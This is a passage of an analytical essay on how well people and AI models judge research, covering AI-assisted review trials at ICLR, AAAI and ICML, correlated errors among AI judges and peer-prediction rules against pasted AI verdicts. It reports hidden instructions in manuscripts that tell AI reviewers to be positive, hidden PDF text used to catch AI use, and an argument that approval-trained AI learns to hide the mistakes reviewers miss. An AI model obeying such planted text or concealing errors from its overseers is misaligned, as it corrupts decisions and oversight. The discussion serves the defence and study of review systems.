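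To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 objections separately, and two others rated some of them. The raters then met for seven to eight hours, or eight to nine minutes per objection, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Using a weighted average across the criteria, each rater's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. Each rater's own scores are part of the group average, so these figures overstate how closely the raters agreed.

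Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, including one between people who held opposite views on whether the objection's conclusion was correct. In one of the three that remained large, the raters found each other's readings of the text implausible. Another depended on how convincing they found a thought experiment about freedom, which one rater scored 0.35 overall and the others 0.70 to 0.78. In the third, they disagreed about whether the text already accounted for the objection.

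Cooper also rechecked most of these ratings alone before the meetings, which reduced the average distance from the group's final view from 0.123 to 0.077. That is most of the improvement that discussion could have brought. AI ratings were available for comparison but seemed to help little beyond the rechecking. This result comes from only one experienced rater, but rechecking is easy to organise, and misreading was one of the most common causes of disagreement in TASTE.

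Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections and 2,140 ratings by August. They estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 against the human ratings. The score is a correlation multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. A ceiling of 0.85 implies that the ratings have a reliability of about 0.72, so two such sets of ratings would order about 76% of pairs the same way, without any filtering for easy cases. The best AI models still scored well below this ceiling.

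The gap between 76% and TASTE's 53% exaggerates how much easier it is to judge arguments. The objections range from nonsense to decisive refutations, and such a wide range raises any correlation. AI wrote about half of the original set, including a disproportionate share of the weak objections. A few close colleagues did nearly all the rating, using a rubric they had developed themselves, so they may share assumptions that outsiders don't.

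Still, the task is narrower, because a rater compares an objection with a text in front of them, whereas someone who scores a proposal has to forecast what an experiment will find and decide how much the result would matter. A fellowship could ask each peer for their strongest objection to a proposal, then ask a second peer whether it holds up. An expert would then weigh a short list of specific problems instead of an average score that hides why the reviewers disagreed. Novices might still miss the most important objection, and because Cooper and colleagues' raters were experienced, their results don't show how often that would happen.

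## AI help for reviewers: trials at ICLR, AAAI and ICML

Novices who struggle to find the most important objection to a project could ask an AI model for help. Three machine-learning conferences have tested AI help for reviewers on real submissions. At ICLR, AI commented on the reviews. AAAI added an AI-written review to every paper, and ICML compared banning AI with allowing limited use. The submissions were finished papers, so the findings apply more directly to novices' first results than to their proposals.

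AI help could lead to reviews that people like more, reviews that catch more errors, or more accurate decisions about which papers to accept, but improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others. A reviewer might write a clear, courteous review of the lie detector without mentioning that it had only learned to spot the word "secretly". Another might mention this among 30 minor complaints, so that the person deciding whether to accept the paper overlooked it.

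| Trial | Did people like the reviews? | Did the reviews catch errors? | Did decisions become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Measured on 100 revised reviews | Not measured | Not measured, only acceptance rates |
| AAAI-26 | Measured in a survey | Measured separately, on papers with planted errors | Not measured |
| ICML 2026 | Measured by area chairs' ratings | Not measured | Not measured, only scores and acceptance rates |

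Acceptance rates can't replace a measure of accuracy, because a conference can accept the same share of papers but choose worse ones.

### Private feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, describe a tool that looked for three faults in reviews: vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It worked like this:

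1. Before reviewing began, the organisers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback.
2. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of the chosen reviews, two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, read it alongside the paper and drafted comments.
3. Other copies merged the drafts, removed trivial or inaccurate comments and formatted the rest.
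4. Automated tests checked the feedback, for example to make sure that it didn't just repeat the review.
5. The reviewer received the feedback privately and could ignore it.

The AI feedback cost about 50 cents per review. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect because it leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because the AI found nothing to improve. If reviewers revised those at the control group's rate, they revised about 24% of all the selected reviews, still 14 or 15 percentage points more than in the control group.

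Reviews that people revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average. Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. The result shows that the advice helped when people followed it. Most people who received it changed nothing in their reviews.

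Clearer reviews don't necessarily reflect better judgement. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The AI replied that the paper seemed to include results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The new question is more specific, but nothing suggests that the reviewer understood the paper's merits better. By design, the tool didn't suggest new criticisms, so it couldn't help a reviewer who had missed a flaw. It also rarely corrected misunderstandings, because it had to be certain and quote the relevant passage.

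The ICLR trial found no clear effect on decisions. The conference accepted 32.3% of the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one review chosen for feedback, and 30.8% of the roughly 3,850 others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points. Average changes in scores didn't differ significantly either. According to ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the feedback was meant to improve discussion between authors and reviewers, without arguing for or against any paper. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been chosen for feedback, and reviewers' responses were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement, although longer replies also take more time to write and read.

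*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 reviewers, who rated the tool's usefulness at 4.24 out of 7, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The respondents were probably keener on the tool than most reviewers, since 57% said they had revised a review, about twice the rate in the trial. One described making "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise (a correlation of −0.30). If that holds more widely, near-peers would follow such advice more often than senior researchers, but 51 people are too few to be sure.

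### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and had AI write complete reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review for the 2026 conference received a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace human reviewers, but senior reviewers could read them when deciding which papers to reject early.

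A language model examined each paper in five stages, looking for problems with its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the reviewing committee. Each response rated one human or AI review by scoring agreement with statements about it from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of the nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61), suggesting improvements to presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49), and thoroughness (0.48). They did worse on the other three,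 with respondents more inclined to say that they overemphasised minor issues (by 0.38 points), made technical errors (0.22) and gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

These figures measure people's opinions of the reviews, and they may be biased because respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. The mix of raters also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may resent human reviewers, whose scores can get a paper rejected, more than an AI that gives no score, and they did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

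Other studies avoid the labelling problem by hiding who wrote each review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The judges were an AI model and former journal editors, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). King and Worthington also cite a study of 40 cardiology manuscripts in which two editors, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. But in another study they cite, of 119 medical articles, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. On balance, these results support AAAI's finding that people can prefer AI reviews, at least from recent models.

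The written comments in the AAAI survey were more critical. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also complained of nitpicking, excessive length, misread equations and tables, and a shallow grasp of particular research areas. Among committee members, who could agree with both statements, 47% said the AI had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

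Because every paper received an AI review, there was no control group, and nobody can say which decisions would have been different without one.

### Errors planted in papers

Biswas and colleagues tested error detection separately. They made 783 flawed copies of papers accepted for the previous year's conference, using a language model to insert one error into each copy. They reviewed the copies with the full AAAI system and with a single prompt that just asked for a review, then used another model to judge whether each review had identified the inserted error.

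| What the planted error affected | Flawed papers | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

This is good evidence that working through a paper in stages catches more errors, and a fellowship could copy the method cheaply. But the system was weakest on significance, which is most of what reviewers have to judge in an alignment proposal. The significance stage caught 53% of significance errors, more than the final review did, so the model dropped some correct criticisms when it combined its notes. Organisers could avoid this by giving reviewers the notes from each stage along with the final review.

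AAAI's test didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show that AI catches more errors than people do. Human reviewers may catch few errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. That flaw was different from AAAI's and probably hard to spot, so the 1-in-79 rate isn't directly comparable with AAAI's 64%.

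AAAI's test also counted only the real problems that a review found, not the false ones it raised, so a review could score well by listing every conceivable problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviews. GPT-5 covered more of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified than another human reviewer did, but most of its lead disappeared when the study compared equal numbers of concerns. Novices are less able than experienced researchers to pick out the few concerns that matter from a list of 36, so they might need an AI tool that has to choose its three most serious objections.

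Fichtl and colleagues also asked for scores, which AAAI had left out. On 50 ICLR submissions, GPT-5's average score was 6.8 out of 10, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. Its scores still correlated with the human average at 0.62, slightly higher than the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees. With only 50 papers, though, the confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.77. Two other models gave nearly every paper about 8, and their scores had no significant relation to the human ones. GPT-5's scores might therefore help to rank papers but would be useless against a fixed pass mark, and agreement with human reviewers doesn't make them accurate.

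### A ban against limited use at ICML 2026

ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, the organisers were worried about authors who submit many small variations on the same theme, which AI tools make easier. Authors had to nominate a qualified reviewer with every paper. The conference banned reviewers from using AI in 2025, but surveys showed that the community was divided, so the organisers wrote two policies for 2026.

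*LLM Policy* explains that ICML set two policies to accommodate reviewers' working habits while respecting authors who didn't want their papers fed to AI models. Under the conservative policy, reviewers couldn't use AI at all. Under the permissive one, they could use it to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or draft the review. For 29% of main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred limited use, and half were happy with either.

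Kim and colleagues used this flexibility to run two experiments:

- **Papers.** Of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed limited use, they randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and compared them with the rest.
- **Reviewers.** They took reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI, and randomly gave 1,008 the ban and 912 limited use. They then compared reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had reviews from both groups.

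| | Papers under the ban | Papers allowing limited use | Same paper: limited use minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not applicable |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Area chairs' rating of the review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

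The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or the acceptance rate. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use AI. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher in the first experiment but not in the second. About half of the gain in the first disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. They also cite a NeurIPS 2022 experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text. This casts some doubt on the blind comparison at ICLR too, since the revised reviews there were longer.

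### How many reviewers followed the rules

The organisers caught some rule-breakers by hiding text in each PDF that told an AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose nominated reviewers had broken the rule. But the trick catches only people who paste a paper into an AI model and copy its output carelessly, and other evidence suggests that far more people used AI.

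| Evidence of AI use | Under the ban | Under limited use |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden phrases appeared in the review | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| The reviewer admitted using AI in an anonymous survey | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| A detector didn't classify the review as human-written | 52% | 65% |

Each method has errors. The survey's 1,486 respondents were volunteers, the organisers had excluded people they had caught breaking the rules, and reviewers who had won the conference's top award were overrepresented. The detector (Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-generated text) makes mistakes, and it can't detect someone who used AI only to understand a paper. The true rate under the ban is probably above 22.5%, because some people would not admit breaking the rule even anonymously.

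Among reviewers allowed limited use of AI, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. For example, 24% had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths and weaknesses. Another 41% had used it to check technical correctness, which the rules didn't mention. Reviewers blamed heavy workloads and uncertainty about what was allowed. A fellowship could address both by assigning each reviewer fewer projects and giving examples of permitted prompts.

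Fichtl and colleagues surveyed 63 AI conferences in May 2026 and found that 51% allowed reviewers some use of AI, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. AAAI was the only conference that ran its own AI reviewing system. Of the 48 medical journals surveyed, 58% banned reviewers from using AI. ICLR 2026 told reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for what it wrote. A disclosure rule fits what reviewers actually do better than a ban does, although both depend on reviewers' honesty.

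### What the ICML result can and cannot show

The experiments tested the effect of a rule. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI research and peer review, likewise warns that ICML randomised rules about assistance rather than handing the judging to AI. Replacing a ban with limited permission probably won't change a conference's average scores or acceptance rate by much.

The effect of AI itself is harder to establish, because the two groups' behaviour differed less than their rules did. In the first experiment, papers that allowed AI could also go to reviewers who were banned from using it, and only about 60% of those papers' reviews came from reviewers allowed to use it. In the second, every reviewer had a clear policy, but many broke it.

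Dividing the rule's effect on scores by the difference in AI use it produced gives a rough estimate of the effect of using AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores on the same paper runs from −0.07 to +0.07. If AI use differed by 69 percentage points, as estimated from the survey, then using AI changed a reviewer's score by at most about 0.1 points on average. If it differed by only 13 percentage points, as estimated from the detector, the average change could have been as large as about half a point in either direction, on a scale from 1 to 6. This assumes that the rule affected scores only by changing whether people used AI.

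Even if every reviewer had obeyed the ban, comparing average scores would not have shown whether AI made reviews more accurate. If AI helped reviewers notice hidden flaws in some papers and overlooked strengths in others, scores would fall for the first group and rise for the second, and the average might not change even though decisions had improved. The average would look the same if AI had misled reviewers equally often in both directions.

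Of the surveyed reviewers who used AI, 76% said it had improved their reviews and 57% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. But in both experiments, reviewers who could use AI reported almost the same confidence as those banned from using it, and area chairs saw little or no difference in review quality. The survey and the experiments covered different groups of people, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust reviewers who say AI has made them better judges.

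### Measuring accuracy directly

Newer trials will fill some of these gaps. NeurIPS designed one for 2026 in which volunteers review each paper without AI, with an AI model built into the reviewing website, or with the same model and more guidance on how to use it. The website records every exchange with the model, so researchers will know how reviewers used it, although reviewers could still consult another model privately. The main judges of quality are again area chairs, who don't know which reviews had help. At EMNLP 2026, researchers are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI-written reviews, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026). This should help show how many of the AI's criticisms are right.

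A fellowship could test accuracy more directly by giving reviewers projects whose faults it already knows. Organisers would take some sound write-ups, plant a serious flaw in half of them, and randomly decide which near-peers could use AI. Each reviewer would decide whether a project should pass and name its worst problem. Leaving half the projects sound would prevent reviewers from getting a perfect score by rejecting everything.

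The number of reviews such a trial needs depends on how much AI helps. If AI raised the share of planted flaws that reviewers caught from 30% to 60%, about 42 reviews of flawed projects in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it raised the share only to 45%, the trial would need about 160 in each group. Both numbers would need to be somewhat higher in practice, because each reviewer would contribute several reviews, which aren't fully independent. The larger trial would take several cohorts, or several programmes working together. Either trial would test only whether reviewers can recognise unsound work, not whether they can judge importance, because nobody can plant a known level of importance in a proposal.

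## Errors and manipulation when AI does the judging

In the conference trials, people officially made the final judgments. A fellowship short of readers might let an AI model decide which projects pass, and novice reviewers can privately paste a model's verdict into the form. Unlike human peers, an AI judge doesn't get tired or compete for a place. But it has its own biases, and different models often make the same mistakes.

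### Too lenient or too strict

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a flawed research plan before anyone runs the experiments. They selected 1,099 of 35,209 ICLR submissions, choosing papers whose reviewers had mostly agreed that the work was sound (641) or unsound (458). A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, leaving out the results. Twelve models judged the plans, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong.

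| | Weak plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 74% | 92% |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, strict prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 72% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 28% | 66% |

On average, the strict prompt changed how readily the models passed plans but did not make them better at telling sound plans from weak ones. In a batch where half the plans are weak, the average model would judge about 59% of plans correctly with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one. The ordinary prompt would reject only 8% of the sound plans, but it would pass 83% of the batch, so it would save experts little reading.

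Organisers could get more information from the same models by ranking the plans. They could run Claude Opus 4.6 with both prompts and put plans that passed both at the top, those that passed only the ordinary prompt in the middle, and the rest at the bottom. A sound plan would then rank above a weak one about 73% of the time, counting ties as half and assuming that every plan that passed the strict prompt also passed the ordinary one. That figure is optimistic because Ho and colleagues left out middling plans, which are common in real batches.

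Twelve machine-learning researchers also judged 327 of the plans, one researcher per plan. The published percentages imply that they agreed with the conference's reviewers on 260 plans, or 80%. They approved 8% of the plans that the reviewers had considered weak and rejected 42% of those that the reviewers had considered sound. If weak and sound plans count equally, the researchers' agreement with the reviewers was 75%, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on the same plans. That lead could be partly luck. The conference's reviewers had also seen the results, which may have revealed strengths that nobody could have found in the plan.

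Models are much better at spotting severe faults. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound plans, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An AI check for such faults could be useful even if the same model judges ordinary plans poorly. All the models tested are older than those now available, and Claude Opus 5.5's success at designing experiments in TasteVal suggests that newer ones would do better.

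AI looks more capable on finished papers. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) combined reviews from copies of one model that were given different instructions, such as focusing on theory or on experiments. The combined verdict matched ICLR's decision on 81.8% of 1,963 submissions, while the average human reviewer matched it on 83.9%. Rejecting every paper would have matched about 55%. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their own scores helped determine the decisions. The system was weaker at assessing novelty and theoretical contributions.

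Forecasting which work will matter seems harder. For *TastyBench*, researchers gave models short descriptions of 38 papers on training language models and asked which project in each pair to pursue, or which would gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted citations poorly. Gemini's rankings reached a correlation of 0.525 with the real ones, which means it ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The researchers call citation speed a flawed measure because it may reflect the authors' fame or computing budget. Nobody knows how well people would do on the same test.

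### Taste learned from journals

Models do much better at predicting a field's verdicts if they learn from its past ones. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They then trained models to predict an article's tier from a summary of its research question and theory. In management, they compared the models with people on 120 articles:

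| Judge | Correct tier (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| 11 general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, by majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The two majority votes leave out ties, and the editors tied on 31 of the 120 articles. The trained model had an advantage because it had studied 4,479 examples of the exact sorting it had to reproduce. Journals also choose articles for their methods and results, which none of the judges saw.

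The junior researchers are the more interesting comparison for a fellowship. Individually, they were right 31.7% of the time, against 36.2% for the editors, and the accuracy of equal-sized panels did not differ significantly. A person's career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict their accuracy. As at ALMA, the juniors did about as well as their seniors, though accuracy was low in both groups.

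General-purpose models were again better at comparing than at grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the article from the better journal in 77% of 300 pairs, and a trained version of GPT-4.1 did so in 84%. The trained models were also more accurate when they were more confident. Across the eight fields, they were right about 95% of the time on the tenth of articles where their confidence was highest, so an organiser could act on those verdicts and send the rest to people.

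In alignment, this kind of taste would reward proposals that resemble what leading venues have already accepted, with familiar questions, established methods and the expected vocabulary. It would miss proposals unlike anything in the record. For example, a model trained on papers published before anyone studied whether AI systems conceal their aims might have rejected a proposal for a lie detector with high confidence, because it would have resembled none of the past successes. Gong and colleagues warn that these models may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms.

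A young field also has a short record, and its standards change quickly. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 judged 46.7% of recent ones correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model with newer examples, and it rated about 50% too many articles "exceptional". Training on another field's record may not help much. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% accuracy in the other seven social sciences, so a model trained on machine-learning conference decisions might not transfer well to alignment.

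Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, raises a related objection to automatic checks of scientific quality. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have rejected it. Hullman thinks AI is well suited to checking for plagiarism, fake citations and missing materials, but objects to organisers using similar checks to rank the value of research.

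### What AI-assisted reviews leave out

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, used software to label the topic of each sentence in ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from 2016 to 2025. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-assisted were longer than the others, with more summary of the paper and less attention to originality. Reviews by people who reported the lowest confidence have grown longer since 2023. A novice reading about an unfamiliar topic is in much the same position as those reviewers.

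The study was observational, so the reviewers who used AI may have already cared less about originality. The detector relied partly on a list of words that AI models overuse, and would have missed careful AI users. Still, the pattern fits the complaints about novelty at AAAI.

AI may also make reviewers more generous. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an analysis of ICLR reviews, at least 15.8% of which were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, and raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. ICML's randomised comparison found no such difference, but it tested the effect of allowing reviewers limited AI help, whereas some ICLR reviewers may have let AI write the whole review.

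Other biases resemble human ones. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI reviews favoured highly ranked institutions and showed subtle gender biases. Hiding authors' names and affiliations, as ALMA does, would remove the obvious cues. Any remaining bias affects every project the same model judges, whereas human reviewers' personal preferences partly cancel out.

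### Why a panel of AI judges adds little

AI makes it easy to collect ten reviews instead of three, but the extra reviews are worth much less than they would be from people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families answer 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and marked them against the majority view of 100 people. If k judges' errors correlate at φ on average, they are worth about

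k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine of them were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined the panel, the total could never exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On the same measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the set of questions.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best member on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate models hardly helped. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that differ from most people's, but a fellowship using such a panel to predict what its experts would think would have the same problem.

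Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading their verdicts from both their answers and their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between families. But pairs of models both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them, and with another method the order reversed.

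Their formula explains why. If two judges each wrongly approve a share p of the weak projects, and their errors correlate at ρ, they will both approve a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two models each approve 74% of weak plans, like the average model in SoundnessBench. They would both approve 55% of them if their errors were independent, 60% if the errors correlated at 0.26, as for models from different families, and 62% at 0.36, as for models from the same family. Choosing the second model from a different family would spare experts about one weak plan in 50. GPT-5.4 approved 35%, so using it alone would spare them far more. The correlations come from a different task, so these numbers are only illustrative.

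Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. People and AI may complement each other better than two AI models do. On the 89 management articles where the editors' vote wasn't tied, the editors, a pair of trained models, or both chose the right tier 77.5% of the time. That is an upper limit on the accuracy of choosing between them, since an organiser wouldn't know which to believe when they disagreed, but it shows that they often made mistakes on different articles. Organisers would lose this advantage if the human reviewers read the AI's verdict before forming their own.

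### Paying reviewers who paste an AI's verdict

Shared errors are especially damaging to peer prediction. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben earned 0.08 per shared project for careful reading and 0.405 for reporting polish. Suppose they both paste the verdicts of one AI model, which calls half the projects good and always gives the same verdict on the same project. Their reports match on every shared project and on half the comparisons between different projects, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about six times the reward for honest effort. As with polish, they can do this without conspiring, just by using the same popular chatbot.

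Reviewers who copy a more lenient model earn a smaller reward, but still more than they would by reviewing honestly. The average model in SoundnessBench approved 84% of the plans with the ordinary prompt, and two reviewers who pasted identical verdicts at that rate would earn 0.26. The two reviewers could also use different models. If each model rates half the projects as good, the reward is half the correlation between the models' verdicts, so any correlation above 0.16 earns the reviewers more than careful reading would.

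Ana would have a reason to paste in AI verdicts even if everyone else read carefully. Her reward would then depend on how well her verdicts separate good projects from weak ones. GPT-5.4 approved 75% of sound plans and 35% of weak ones, a gap of about 40 percentage points. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time has the same gap. Ana would earn the same 0.08 by pasting GPT-5.4's verdicts, and she would save the hours of reading.

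Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed a rule to prevent this. Applied to Ana and Ben, it works as follows:

1. The organisers have an AI model judge the projects themselves.
2. Ana and Ben each gain a point if their verdicts on a shared project match.
3. They lose a point if their verdicts on two different projects match, as before, but the organisers choose those projects from the ones that got the same AI verdict as the shared project.

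If Ana and Ben paste that model's verdict, they match in step 3 whenever they match in step 2, so they earn nothing. Careful readers still earn about 0.07, assuming the AI is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. In effect, the organisers pay reviewers for information that the AI's verdict lacks.

The researchers tested the rule on four sets of human judgements, such as whether a comment was toxic or which of two chatbot answers was better, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. On the chatbot answers, the new rule's AUC for telling workers from cheaters was 0.85, against 0.70 for the Correlated Agreement rule. On the other three sets, the two rules performed about equally, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for the new rule and 0.84 to 0.92 for Correlated Agreement.

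The rule works best if organisers use the same model as the cheaters, because a different model removes less of the matching. It also protects only weakly against people who read the project and then blend their opinion with the AI's. The workers had also each judged dozens of items, often more than a hundred, far more than any fellow would review.

Peer prediction can also evaluate the AI judges. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answers help predict other participants' answers, and reports that this resists deception. The method might still overrate models that make the same mistakes, since their answers would help predict each other.

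Planted flaws are simpler, but they need an extra step now that reviewers can use AI. AAAI's system caught 64% of planted errors, so someone who pasted its reviews would often pass the test. Organisers could run an AI reviewer on each doctored project and keep only the flaws it misses. The flaws should also fit the surrounding text, because otherwise reviewers might spot them without thinking about the science. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used AI to insert 1,164 contradictions into conference papers, and people who checked 50 of them thought that 34% didn't fit.

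### Authors who write for the AI judge

An AI judge has no rivals to mark down, but authors still have a reason to influence it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a 2025 Nature report that some authors had hidden instructions in their manuscripts telling AI reviewers to be positive. Teo and colleagues found that AI reviewing systems remained vulnerable to manipulation, including their own, which was good at detecting errors. Organisers who use AI for triage should therefore treat a favourable verdict as weaker evidence than an unfavourable one, and have people check a sample of the projects that passed.

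If the judge is a popular model, authors can exploit it without hidden text by running it on their own drafts and revising until its review is favorable. This improves the project if the model's criticisms are right, but if the model mainly responds to wording, only the wording improves. Hullman argues that no AI reviewer can be immune to this, because people put more effort into whatever a filter can detect and less into what it can't. A fellow who knows that the filter detects robustness checks will add one, possibly in the time that would have gone into finding a better question.

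Now that AI also writes many of the submissions, polish is no longer a sign of effort, and organisers can't rely on authors to say how much help they had. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use, since people trust them less when they do. The same paper cites a study in which human reviewers gave lower scores to weak papers that contained detectable AI text, but not to strong ones. AI reviewers tend to rate AI-written papers above human-written ones, so a fellow who writes without AI help could be at a disadvantage.

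If everyone used AI to write, reviewers might agree less often but judge better. In the earlier example, reviewers' scores correlate at 0.2, half because they share a sense of quality and half because they share a liking for polish. The average score of a panel of ten then correlates with true quality at 0.60. If every report were equally polished, two reviewers would order 54% of pairs of reports the same way instead of 56%, but the panel's correlation with quality would rise to 0.75. This assumes that polish never indicated quality. If careful researchers used to write more clearly, reviewers would also lose a useful clue.

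### Mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice

AI increasingly does the research as well as the writing, and its errors may be harder for people to find. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a distinction like Carlsmith's between tasks with clear criteria and tasks without them, such as deciding what a result implies about a future system. Human judgement is systematically wrong on some tasks without clear criteria. They argue that AI trained to win human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers tend to miss.

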